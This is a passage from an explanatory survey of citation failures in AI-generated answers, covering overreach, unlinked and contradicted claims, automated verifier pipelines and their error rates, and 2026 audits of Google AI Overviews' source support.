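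The models are old, and the percentages probably overstate the problem even for them, because the method checks grammar rather than entailment. For example, it counts the change from saying coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats to saying it "does not significantly increase" them, which many readers would accept as a fair report. Other changes clearly overstate the source, such as the change from "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes to "lowers" it.

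In the more recent *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT and Gemini models drafted updates to a lymphoma guideline. Both tended to describe modest effects as "practice-changing", and Gemini often presented early-phase results as the standard of care.

### How often people do the same

People also cite papers for things the papers don't show. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 references in medical writing against their sources. They estimate that 16.9% of the references were wrong in some way and that 8.0% had a major error, which usually means the source didn't support the claim at all. For example, one author made a confident statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Minor errors include writing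 "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The rate hasn't improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, gave a higher estimate of 25.4%, but the difference comes from a change of method. The new analysis accounts for papers that cite one reference several times, and applying its method to the older studies gives 17.0%.

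The agents in *OpenBioRQ* seem to cite less accurately than the people in these studies. By GLM-5.1's count, the agents' citations failed completely about twice as often, and they fell partly short far more often. The true gap may be smaller, because the agents were answering unsolved questions, a model judged the citations from abstracts, and Opus 4.7 put complete failures at 10.6%, not far above the human rate. Peters and Chin-Yee offer a cleaner comparison, because people and models summarized the same 100 medical articles. The expert summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. But those experts were writing for other doctors, and a press office might have drawn broader conclusions.

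Citation overreach by human writers can become less common. *Written drug promotion from pharmaceutical companies to general practitioners* checked advertising claims in Norway against their references. The share of claims that stretched a reference in the drug's favor or left out relevant information fell from 13% in 2004 to 4% in 2023–24, although the later figure is only three of 78 claims.

### Where inference ends and overreach begins

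An answer couldn't draw conclusions if every claim had to repeat its source. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, propose telling readers how a source supports a claim as well as whether it does. Their candidate categories are direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that depends on added assumptions. They haven't yet tested whether people can apply these categories consistently, but the categories help to distinguish reasonable inference from overreach.

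The sentence "The cat sat on the mat" implies by deduction that the cat is able to sit. The claim that an animal sat on the mat also assumes that cats are animals, which every reader will grant. Both claims pass the entailment test. A harder example is the quarterly report of a fictional company, Acme, which gives "total revenue" as $847.2 million. An answer of "over $847 million" is safe, but one that calls the figure Acme's "revenue" assumes that the user meant total revenue, which is likely but not certain.

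Answering "Is Acme doing well?" also requires a judgment. The report may show rising revenue, but somebody has to decide whether that amounts to doing well, and a reader who cares about debt could accept every figure and reject the conclusion. Citing the report for "Acme is doing well" is therefore an overreach. If the report shows the rise, an answer can cite it for "Acme's revenue rose, and by that measure it is doing well", because this wording states the assumption and the reader can disagree with it.

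Sarkar and colleagues see a difficulty with this approach because almost any inference can be described as needing a hidden assumption. A workable rule is to ignore assumptions that no one in the intended audience would dispute and to state the rest. Inductive steps should be stated too. A trial in 500 patients is evidence about other patients but doesn't entail anything about them, so an answer should present the wider conclusion as an inference from the trial and cite the trial only for its result.

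The category alone doesn't determine whether a citation overreaches, since a word-for-word quotation can mislead, like the line from *The Giving Tree*, and a long deduction can be sound. The audience also matters. Lawyers routinely cite a case because its reasoning applies by analogy, and other lawyers understand this. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about a tenancy dispute may take the same citation to mean that a court has already decided the point.

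### Repairing an overreach

The usual repair is to narrow the claim until the passage entails it. The dulaglutide claim would become "In a 26-week trial, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes." This leaves out the doses, but a past-tense report of a trial's results can omit details without going beyond the source. In a general statement about the drug, every omission widens the claim. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore recommend that developers make models summarize results in the past tense.

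Adding "may" or "suggests" only partly repairs an overreaching claim, because it lowers the claim's certainty without narrowing its scope. "Dulaglutide may be safe for young people" still concerns safety, which the cited conclusion doesn't address. Peters and Chin-Yee found hedges of this kind in many of the broadened summaries.

Splitting works well for a compound claim. The museum's opening date keeps its citation, and its size becomes a separate claim that needs its own source. Each citation should then directly follow the words it supports, as Baethge and Jergas also advise human authors.

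When a claim is correct but the cited passage does not establish it, the system should keep the wording and cite a better passage. In the casino case, it should cite page 364 instead of page 371. The system should look for a better passage before narrowing a claim, since otherwise it may weaken one that another page fully supports.

Citing a second passage sometimes fixes the problem. In the Kinshasa example, the answer needed to cite both the coup report and the document that names the capital. But two relevant passages together may still not establish a claim. If one study shows that a drug lowers blood pressure and another shows that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke, it doesn't follow that the drug prevents strokes, because the drug might have other effects that cancel the benefit. The answer can report both findings, but to claim that the drug prevents strokes, it needs to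 cite a study that measured the drug's effect on strokes.

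## Detecting each failure

A system has to identify a failure before it can repair it, because the right repair may be to narrow the claim, replace its citation or correct its content. A person can do this for the five claims about the ferry in a few minutes, but a service that answers thousands of questions an hour needs a program to do it, and the program will make mistakes.

### A checking pipeline

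The checker starts with the answer, its citations and everything the search returned. It then works through four steps.

1. **Extract the claims.** It splits the answer into claims that make sense alone, keeps their conditions and hedges, and records which citations belong to each. (Claim normalization is a variant of this step for scientific papers.)
2. **Find the best passages.** For each claim, it searches all the retrieved evidence, cited or not, for the passages most likely to support or contradict it.
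3. **Compare.** A verifier compares the claim with the best passages, which can reveal a contradiction or some support that the answer didn't cite. It also compares the claim with the cited passages, which shows whether the citation works.
4. **Assign a label.** The checker applies the tests for contradiction, entailment, link and topic, in that order.

Errors in one step carry into later steps. For example, if the search in step 2 misses the passage that gives the last departure as 17:30, the verifier cannot detect the contradiction.

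Checking a whole text can be as accurate as checking it claim by claim. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested both methods on four sets of summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones it catches, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it checked separate claims and up to 77.4% when it read the whole summary, though the prompts also differed and may account for some of the gap. Even if it is less accurate, checking separate claims is worthwhile because a verdict on a whole summary doesn't identify the claim that needs repair.

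### Why three labels aren't enough

Many verifiers are natural language inference (NLI) models, which classify the relation between a passage and a claim as entailment, neutral or contradiction. These labels work well for the ferry's weekday schedule, which P1 entails, and for the 18:30 departure, which P1 contradicts. They can't separate an unlinked claim from an overreach, because both are labeled neutral. The last row of this table adds an invented variation in which the answer cites a page about a different ferry.

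| Claim | Citation | NLI result | Working link? | On topic? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles travel free | P2 | Neutral | Yes | Yes | Overreach |
| The crossing takes 25 minutes | None | Neutral against P1, P2 and P3 | No | No page to test | Unlinked |
| The crossing takes 25 minutes | A page about another ferry | Neutral | Yes | No | Unlinked |

A neutral result does not show whether the answer cited the passage or whether the passage is on the right subject. A program can check the link without a language model by looking for a citation and requesting the page. Checking the subject takes some judgment.

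Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, separately tested whether each link worked, whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. They used a single long report on 25 subjects, with 624 pairs of claims and citations, and planted errors in about 60% of the claims. The links worked in 98.4% of the pairs and the source was relevant in 79.3%, but it supported the claim in 18.4%. In one pair, the source is relevant but does not support the claim, because the report describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and the cited calculus textbook defines it as an infinite one.

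A yes-or-no test of support doesn't show whether a source contradicts a claim or merely fails to support it. A natural language inference (NLI) model detects the contradiction but can't tell an unlinked claim from citation overreach. The link and relevance tests can make that distinction, so a checker needs them as well as an NLI model.

The topic test also needs careful wording. Leung and colleagues asked in their relevance prompt, among other things, whether the page provided supporting information. The models that helped label the data often gave different labels to pages that were on the right subject but didn't support the claim, and 263 of the models' 378 disagreements were about relevance. Asking only whether the page and the claim share a person, thing or event would avoid this confusion.

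Another approach is to train a classifier on finer labels. In *NLPCC 2026 Task 10*, Li, Li and Wan (2026) describe a competition entry that labels scientific citations as supported, overstate, topical match or irrelevant. "Overstate" and "topical match" are both forms of overreach, and a claim with only an irrelevant citation is unlinked. One of their classifiers recognized 352 of 375 overstated claims and labeled only six as supported. It did worse on irrelevant citations, labeling 46 of 382 as one of the two forms of overreach.

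These results are probably optimistic because claims about the same paper could appear in both the training and test data. The competition also had no label for contradiction.

### Citation recall and precision

Published scores often reduce all of this to two numbers. The attribution survey by Li and colleagues traces the ideas behind them to a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Nelson Liu and colleagues. An answer's citations should fully back every claim, and each citation should support the claim it is attached to. As formulas:

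citation recall = claims fully supported by their own citations / all claims

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

ALCE, another 2023 benchmark for cited answers, uses an NLI model to decide what counts as support.

In the ferry answer, only the weekday claim has a citation that supports it, so recall is 1/5, or 20%. One of the answer's three citations supports its claim, so precision is 1/3, or 33%. Another useful measure is the share of claims that any retrieved passage supports, whether or not the answer cites it. The weekday schedule and the fare qualify, which gives 2/5, or 40%.

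Each number hides something:

- Recall gives the uncited but correct fare the same zero as the wrong departure time.
- Precision ignores claims without citations. If the system simply deleted its two bad citations, precision would rise to 100%, and the traveler would still miss the last boat.
- The 40% figure ignores citations, so it counts the fare as a success even though the reader has no link to P3.

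The gap between 20% and 40% shows how much the system could gain by correcting its links without changing the text of its answer. But readers can't tell from any of the three numbers that the answer contains a contradiction, so a report on a system's citations should also give a count for each label.

Precision also needs a rule for passages that support a claim only in combination. In the Kinshasa example, both citations would count as bad if each had to support the claim by itself. A fairer rule is to count a citation as good if it supports the claim alone, or if the cited passages support the claim together but wouldn't without it.

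### Early results with three labels

In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted verifiers to identify the type of error. They labeled an answer "attributable" if the reference fully supports it, "contradictory" if it conflicts with the reference, and "extrapolatory" if the reference doesn't contain enough information.

Like "neutral", the label "extrapolatory" doesn't separate citation overreach from unlinked claims. One example given for the label is a claim about gas prices in California that cites an article about prices across the US, which is an overreach. Another is a claim about the apostle Paul's "thorn in his side" that cites a page about the Old English letter thorn. This claim is unlinked because the source is unrelated.

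"Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models" tested models on 242 examples from New Bing, Microsoft's AI search engine. GPT-4 reached an accuracy of 81–83% according to the paper's text, although its results table gives 84–85%. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's F1 score was 0.87 for attributable answers and 0.90 for extrapolatory ones, but only 0.45 for contradictory ones. Worked examples raised the score for contradictory answers to 0.53.

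When models missed a contradiction, they most often labelled the claim attributable. This is the worst mistake they could make, because it marks a claim as supported when the source contradicts it. In one case, an answer gave the average salary of an Amazon software engineer as $131,930, but the source gave $132,147. GPT-4 accepted the answer because the figures were very close. Failures to compare details such as numbers and dates accounted for 30.6% of GPT-4's errors.

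### RAGTruth and results by type of error

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger dataset, contains nearly 18,000 responses that six models wrote from supplied text. The responses are answers to questions, news summaries and descriptions of businesses. Two people independently marked the errors in each response. They agreed on whether a response contained an error 91.8% of the time, and on the exact words 78.8% of the time.

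The annotators sorted errors into "conflict" and "baseless information", and labeled each one evident or subtle. A conflict is a contradicted claim. Baseless information is anything else the text doesn't support, so it covers both unlinked claims and citation overreach. The dataset can't separate these two because the responses have no citations. Its "subtle baseless" category, which includes inferred details and added opinions, is the closest to overreach.

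Scores for the whole dataset can mislead. Errors appeared in 68.6% of the business descriptions but only 29.1% of the answers to questions. GPT-4-turbo's F1 score for spotting flawed responses was 0.78 on the descriptions and 0.46 on the answers. A program that flagged every description would have scored about as high on the descriptions, so the gap is weak evidence that GPT-4-turbo was much better at checking them. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) therefore recommends reporting each task separately.

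More recent studies score each type of error separately, and the type a detector misses most depends on how it works. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, trained a small model to hide each word of a response, look for a match in the source, and flag the word if it finds no good match. On RAGTruth, this method caught 76% of evident and 83% of subtle baseless text, but only 16% of evident and 18% of subtle conflicts. A contradicted detail usually sits among words that do match the source. In one article, a pharmacists' association opposes certain laws, but the summary says it "urged" them. The method didn't flag "urged" because the rest of the wording was so similar.

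*Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) reports a similar but smaller gap for an NLI model, which had an AUROC of 0.806 on subtle baseless content and 0.666 on evident conflicts. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad item above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing. SelfCheckGPT, which asks the writing model for more responses and looks for disagreement among them, did better on evident conflicts, at about 0.73, but poorly on subtle baseless content, because the model tended to invent the same details every time. Combining the two kinds of check makes sense, since each does better where the other is weak.

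Some larger language models now detect contradictions fairly well. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested verifiers on scientific claims, 7.5% of which were contradicted.

| Verifier | Contradictions found | F1 on contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 80% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 27% | 0.31 |
| NLI model | 89% | 0.26 |

The three language models were much closer on the other labels, with F1 scores of 0.75–0.80 for supported claims and 0.82–0.85 for claims without enough evidence, so those two labels alone give little reason to prefer Qwen3 to Mistral. The NLI model found the most contradictions but raised so many false alarms that its F1 was the lowest.

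Cases where the sources disagree remain very hard. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gives results for AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset with a separate label for conflicting evidence. No method scored above 0.22 on that label, although the best reached 0.83 on refuted claims. The study attributes the low scores to the label being poorly specified. It also traces most failures across its datasets to problems in the human annotations, and notes that a gap of less than five accuracy points between two systems may be meaningless.

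### FaithBench and FACTS Grounding

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose summaries on which popular detectors disagreed. Experts annotated 660 of these summaries, written by ten models. The experts separated unwanted errors from "benign" additions, which the article doesn't support but readers would accept from general knowledge, and from "questionable" cases, where people might reasonably differ. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 58%.

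That figure comes from cases the researchers deliberately picked to be hard, so it doesn't mean that detectors are barely better than guessing on ordinary text. People found the cases hard too. In the first round, agreement between annotators could be as low as zero on the scale used, which is the level expected by chance.

Tamber and colleagues got much better results from a method called FaithJudge, which shows a judge model other summaries of the same article with human annotations of their errors. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench reached 84.0%. The judge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones. When it could also choose "benign", it correctly labeled only 10 of the 84 benign cases. The method suits a benchmark that reuses the same articles, but a deployed system rarely has human annotations for the documents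 it has just retrieved.

FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard that ranks models by how faithfully they keep to supplied documents, combines the verdicts of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Tamber and colleagues gave the leaderboard's prompt to GPT-4o alone, balanced accuracy averaged 76.6% over their four datasets and 65.9% on FaithBench. These scores measure how well a judge separates faithful from unfaithful text, but not whether it can tell a contradiction from an unsupported addition, even though FaithBench's annotators recorded that difference.

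### How well verifiers catch overreach

Human annotators also miss overreach, which affects every score based on their labels. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's original annotations with a revised set. The revision marked 3,540 additional errors, of which 39%, the largest group, were unsupported generalizations and 18% were inferences stated as facts. If the revised labels are right, a detector would have lost points under the original labels for catching these errors.

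Leung and colleagues' judges seem very good at catching planted errors. They rejected about 86% of the subtlest ones, such as partial truths, and nearly all of the plainest. Their main fault was being too strict, as they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support the claims. Verma found nearly the opposite problem in legal texts, where models accepted many citations to the wrong page of the right case.

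The difference probably comes from the kinds of errors planted. Leung and colleagues mostly altered the claims, so a false number or name was easy to spot against the source. Verma kept the claim and moved the citation to a nearby page, so the model had to notice that the cited page lacked support for the claim. Real overreach includes both kinds, so a verifier tested on only one may be less reliable than its results suggest.

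With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions in Verma's test, up from 48.5%, and its false alarms fell from 15.6% to 13.1%. An ordinary text search would also have helped. Most of the wrong-page citations included a quotation, and when GPT-5 missed one of these, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. A checker should therefore search for quotations before using a model.

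### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 3% of a system's claims are contradicted, and a verifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (The numbers are invented.) In 1,000 claims, 30 are contradicted and the verifier catches 27. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 970, which is 48.5 on average. Only about 36% of its flags (27 of 75.5) are correct.

In general, if p is the share of claims that are contradicted, r the share of those that the verifier catches, and f its rate of false alarms, then

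share of alarms that are right = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

With the same verifier, the share of alarms that are right depends heavily on p, the share of claims that are contradicted. If p were 20%, 82% of the alarms would be right. A benchmark with many planted errors will therefore make a verifier's alarms look far more trustworthy than they will be in use.

The NLI model in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* caught 89% of the contradicted claims, but only 15% of the claims it flagged were actually contradicted. Contradicted claims made up 7.5% of the total, so it must have wrongly flagged about 40% of the rest. A system that automatically rewrote every flagged claim would do far more harm than good.

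Language-model judges also raise more false alarms for contradiction than for other labels. For *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a model's knowledge into encyclopedia articles, human experts reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 for each label. The experts classed only 24 of the 99 claims as refuted, so they disagreed with at least nine of the judge's 33 "refuted" verdicts.

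Lowering the false-alarm rate improves the share of alarms that are correct more than catching the last few errors does. In the invented example, raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% lifts that share only from 36% to 38%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% lifts it from 36% to 74%.

Sending only the flagged claims to a second verifier can remove most false alarms with little extra computation. If the second verifier has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps about 24 of the 27 real contradictions and only 2 or 3 of the 48.5 false alarms. About 91% of the remaining alarms are then correct, but the two verifiers together miss 19% of the contradictions, up from 10% with one. If the second verifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share of correct alarms stays at 36%.

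### Long documents and scattered support

Most of these tests use short texts. The typical FaithBench passage has between 106 and 380 words, and the source texts in RAGTruth average 381. A cited court ruling or clinical guideline can be a hundred pages long. Some verifiers can take in only a few hundred words at a time, so the checker has to split the document and choose which pieces to give them.

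Finding a short list of candidate passages is easier than picking the right one. In the competition on scientific citations, a simple keyword search through the full paper put at least one right paragraph in its top 20 for 98% of the citations that had any. When the system in *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* used one of its models to pick three paragraphs, it included a right one for only 79% of the supported claims. Systems should therefore give the verifier more than the top few passages when possible.

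Splitting a document into passages can also separate a statement from its limits. If one page of a guideline recommends a drug and a later page excludes pregnant women, a verifier given only the page with the recommendation will accept "the drug is recommended for everyone". The verifier should search for exceptions as well as support, and retrieve the text around each passage.

Support spread over several passages causes the opposite mistake. An NLI model that compares the Kinshasa answer with each document separately returns "neutral" twice, even though the two documents together entail the answer. Yue and colleagues tested one reference at a time, so their setup would have the same problem.

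Testing the cited passages together solves this for entailment, but testing them separately is safer for contradiction. If two timetables disagree and the verifier processes them as one text, it may find the one that supports the claim and miss the other. However, separate tests produce more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each passage, a sound claim checked against ten passages has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. It therefore helps to filter out passages about other subjects before testing for contradiction.

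### Judges that share the writer's errors

Yue and colleagues warned that in their best result, GPT-4 was judging text that GPT-4 had written, because the answers came from New Bing, which ran on GPT-4. A model that misreads a table when writing an answer may misread it the same way when checking the answer.

A subtler problem arises when the verifier and the writing model have learned the same information. Suppose the writing model adds a 25-minute crossing time that no passage supports. The verifier may accept the claim because it learned the same figure. Yue and colleagues saw signs of this when GPT-4 overlooked the reference and possibly relied on information from its training.

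Using a judge from another company is sensible but doesn't guarantee independence. In Leung and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed more often than any other two judges, at 93.6%. High agreement could mean that both were usually right, but it gives each fewer chances to correct the other.

A panel of judges has the same limit. In Tamber and colleagues' test of FaithJudge, a majority vote of Qwen, Llama and GPT-4o reached 80.7%, slightly better than GPT-4o alone (79.5%) but worse than o3-mini alone (84.0%). Adding o3-mini to the panel didn't help, because the other three could outvote it.

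A developer can test for this by editing the evidence. If the verifier accepts "the last boat leaves at 17:30" with P1 as evidence, the developer changes the time in P1 to 16:45 and runs the check again. A verifier that still accepts the claim isn't checking it against the passage. The developer can also make the verifier quote the words that support each claim and have a program confirm that those words are in the source. This would catch the invented support in Verma's study, but not a genuine quotation that fails to establish the claim.

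## How often each failure occurs in deployed systems

Measuring how often ordinary users meet a bad claim requires answers from a live product, because a verifier's benchmark score doesn't show this. In 2026, three teams audited Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above the search results and reach about 2.5 billion people a month. The cited sources failed to support 11% of claims in one audit, 33% in another and an estimated 43% of cited statements in the third.

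### Three audits of AI Overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the largest audit. It covers 55,393 trending searches submitted to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026, of which 7,583 returned an overview. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into single claims and compared each claim with the full text of every page its overview cited, producing 98,020 verdicts under five labels.

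| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page reports |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m., a time that a cited page gives for the 2025 ceremony |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024, but one cited page gives 2023 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a cited page says it won't enter lunar orbit |
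| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS, which no cited page mentions |

Xu and colleagues count claims with either of the first two labels as consistent with the sources, for a total of 89.0%. The failures were spread across many overviews. Only 41.9% had none, but just 2.7% had support for less than half of their claims.

Failures were much more common in the health audit. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, to Google in September 2026. They obtained 3,474 usable overviews and counted each paragraph or bullet point as one statement, for a total of 24,060. Of these, 20.8% were factual statements with no citation. Another 17.8% were headings or conversational text, so about a quarter of the factual statements were uncited. A further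 10.9% of all statements cited at least one page that the researchers couldn't read, and the pages they could read didn't support the statement.

That left 12,175 statements to check. A classifier called HallOumi classified 47.1% of them as supported by the cited pages, and Agnoli and colleagues raised the estimate to 56.7% after correcting for the classifier's errors. One overview advised a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

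The overviews had no sources for 17.6% of the questions that the researchers classed as high risk, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones.

Oumi, the startup that makes HallOumi, ran the remaining audit at the request of the New York Times. It searched Google using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of more than 4,000 hard factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) covers 1,609 overviews from the second round. About 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. The cited text supported 67% of the 4,876 individual claims.

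The New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* gives examples of two different failures. The first is a contradicted claim. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google answered that there was no record of an induction, but linked to the organization's own list of members, which includes him. In the second example, Google was asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum. It answered 1987 and cited a Facebook post about the museum that gave no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact about the date, and a Wikipedia page that contradicted itself by giving both 1986 and 1987. A newspaper report from the time shows that the museum opened in 1986.

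### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the Oumi study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. According to Webb, Google would have preferred a smaller set it had built by checking SimpleQA's answers. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other, and left readers to decide whether a Google product needs to be tested on Google's data.

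The complaint about wrong answers in SimpleQA affects the 91% accuracy figure but not the 67%, because checking a claim against a cited passage doesn't involve those answers. The complaint about unrepresentative questions is stronger, and Oumi's reply doesn't address it. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI picked questions that at least one model had failed. Overviews on obscure facts may well have weaker sources than those on ordinary searches.

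Webb also points out that nobody outside Google knows what text Gemini receives before it writes an overview. Oumi had to assume that Gemini receives the passages the links highlight, plus each page's title and address. If Gemini reads whole pages, some of the claims Oumi counted as hallucinations had support in text it never checked.

### Why the results differ

| | Questions | Text checked | Unit | Verifier | Supported |
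|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of every page the overview cites | Single claim | Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.0% |
| Webb, for Oumi | SimpleQA | Highlighted fragments of the cited pages | Single claim | HallOumi++ | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Full text of the pages attached to the statement | Paragraph or bullet | HallOumi | 47.1%, corrected to 56.7% |

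Many links in AI Overviews lead to a highlighted passage within a page, and Oumi checked only those passages. In the ferry example, suppose a link highlights only the first sentence of P1, about weekday service, but the answer also gives the last departure as 17:30, which is in the second sentence. That claim would fail Oumi's test but pass a test on the whole page. A reader who follows the link would probably find the time, so Oumi's test is stricter than most readers need.

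Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that an overview cited, and the median overview cited eight. Agnoli and colleagues accepted support only from the pages attached to the statement. The ferry answer's score similarly depended on the rule used. It was 40% when any retrieved passage could support a claim and 20% when only the claim's own citation could. The stricter rule is closer to what readers experience, because few will open seven other links to find the evidence.

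Health questions don't appear to be harder in Xu and colleagues' data, where the 74 health overviews had the best result of any category, with 94.8% of claims consistent. The two studies' questions were very different, since HealthBench questions average 44 words and often describe a patient's circumstances. But length and complexity explain only a small part of the gap between the studies. When Agnoli and colleagues looked only at shorter, single-turn questions, the uncorrected support rate rose only from 47.1% to 49.9%, and answers to the most complex questions scored about six points lower than answers to the simplest.

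**What counts as a claim.** Xu and colleagues told their extractor to leave out advice and instructions to the reader, so their verifier would never have checked "Keep the child awake" or the many similar sentences in health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues included advice in their health audit, but they counted a paragraph as supported if at least half of its factual sentences passed. They would therefore count a two-sentence paragraph with one unsupported sentence as supported, while Xu and colleagues would count one supported claim and one unsupported claim.

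As a verifier, HallOumi was stricter than human coders, while Grok's few known errors were on the lenient side. Correcting for HallOumi's strictness raises the health audit's figure by about ten points, but that figure is still more than 30 points below the one for trending searches.

No team ran its method on another team's overviews, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributes. Whether a claim is checked against any cited page or only the one attached to it seems likely to matter most.

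### Which failures the audits counted

| Audit and label | Share | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: Incorrect | 2.7% of claims | Contradicted |
| Xu and colleagues: Ambiguous | 1.4% of claims | Sources conflict |
| Xu and colleagues: Omitted | 7.0% of claims | Unlinked or overreach |
| Xu and colleagues: Vague | 4.4% of claims | Supported or overreach |
| Agnoli and colleagues: Uncited | 20.8% of all statements | Unlinked |
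| Agnoli and colleagues: Unsupported | 52.9% of checkable statements, before correction | Any of the three |
| Webb, for Oumi: Unsupported | 33% of claims | Any of the three |

Only Xu and colleagues report a rate of contradiction. Their figure of 2.7% covers only conflicts with pages the overview cited. Pages that Google retrieved but didn't cite could contradict other claims, and outside auditors can't see those pages.

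Only the health audit has a clear rate of unlinked claims, and even that rate is incomplete. Agnoli and colleagues didn't check whether a page cited elsewhere in the overview supported an uncited statement, so their 20.8% includes both statements that only need a link and statements that have no evidence. Claims that cite an unrelated page are also unlinked, but they are in the "unsupported" group.

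None of the three audits gives a rate for citation overreach. Xu and colleagues' results split it between two labels, "omitted" and "vague". The Coachella claim was labelled "omitted", although the cited pages were about Coachella tickets and named other sellers. The Oscars claim was labelled "vague" and counted as a success, although a finishing time for 2025 doesn't establish one for 2026. An example in the verifier's instructions also accepts "The iPhone 16 has an improved camera system" based on a page that mentions only "several hardware upgrades". The Oscars and iPhone claims are both overreaches by the entailment test. If every "vague" claim were an overreach, the share of claims without full support would rise from 11.0% to 15.4%.

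Oumi's verifier, HallOumi++, has finer labels such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge", which would help to separate overreach from harmless additions, but Webb's account gives only the totals for supported and unsupported claims.

### How far to trust the verdicts

Xu and colleagues had two people review 100 of the verifier's verdicts, 20 for each label. The reviewers agreed with 98, including all 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted". This is good evidence that the flagged claims were failures, which can't be assumed when only a few percent of claims are contradicted.

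The review is much weaker evidence about the failures that the verifier missed, because the reviewers checked only 40 of the 87,204 claims it passed. They disagreed with one of the 20 "clear" verdicts, though that error may have been milder than a missed failure, such as a "clear" claim that should have been "vague". One error in 20 is consistent with a true error rate from about 0.1% to 25%. If 5% of the "clear" claims were unsupported, the verifier would have missed about 4,100 failures, and the overall rate would be about 15% instead of 11%. The reviewers also saw only the pages that the verifier had matched to each claim, so they could have missed a contradiction on a page it had overlooked. Checking a random sample of all claims against every cited page would have been a better test.

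The extraction step missed more. In 100 overviews, reviewers found 273 facts that the extractor had left out, so it captured about 83% of the facts. In the paper's worked example, an overview lists four television channels for the 2026 NFL Draft, but the extractor returns only three. The 11% figure therefore covers only the facts that the extractor found, and the rate among the missed facts could be higher or lower.

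Another gap may have inflated the rate of inconsistent claims. Xu and colleagues couldn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, which made up 14.2% of the citations. About 60% of the "incorrect" and "omitted" claims were in overviews that cited at least one such page. Xu and colleagues calculate that the rate would fall to about 5.3% if those pages supported all of these claims. Even as a best case, that figure is too low, because a claim that one cited page contradicts and another supports would become "ambiguous" under their definitions and still count as inconsistent. Reclassifying only the "omitted" claims would give a rate of about 6.7%.

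For the health audit, two coders checked 100 statements. They judged 67 supported, and HallOumi accepted 51 of those, or 76.1%, which is its sensitivity. It rejected 30 of the 33 that the coders rejected, or 90.9%, which is its specificity. Agnoli and colleagues used these rates to correct the result:

corrected support = (observed support + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

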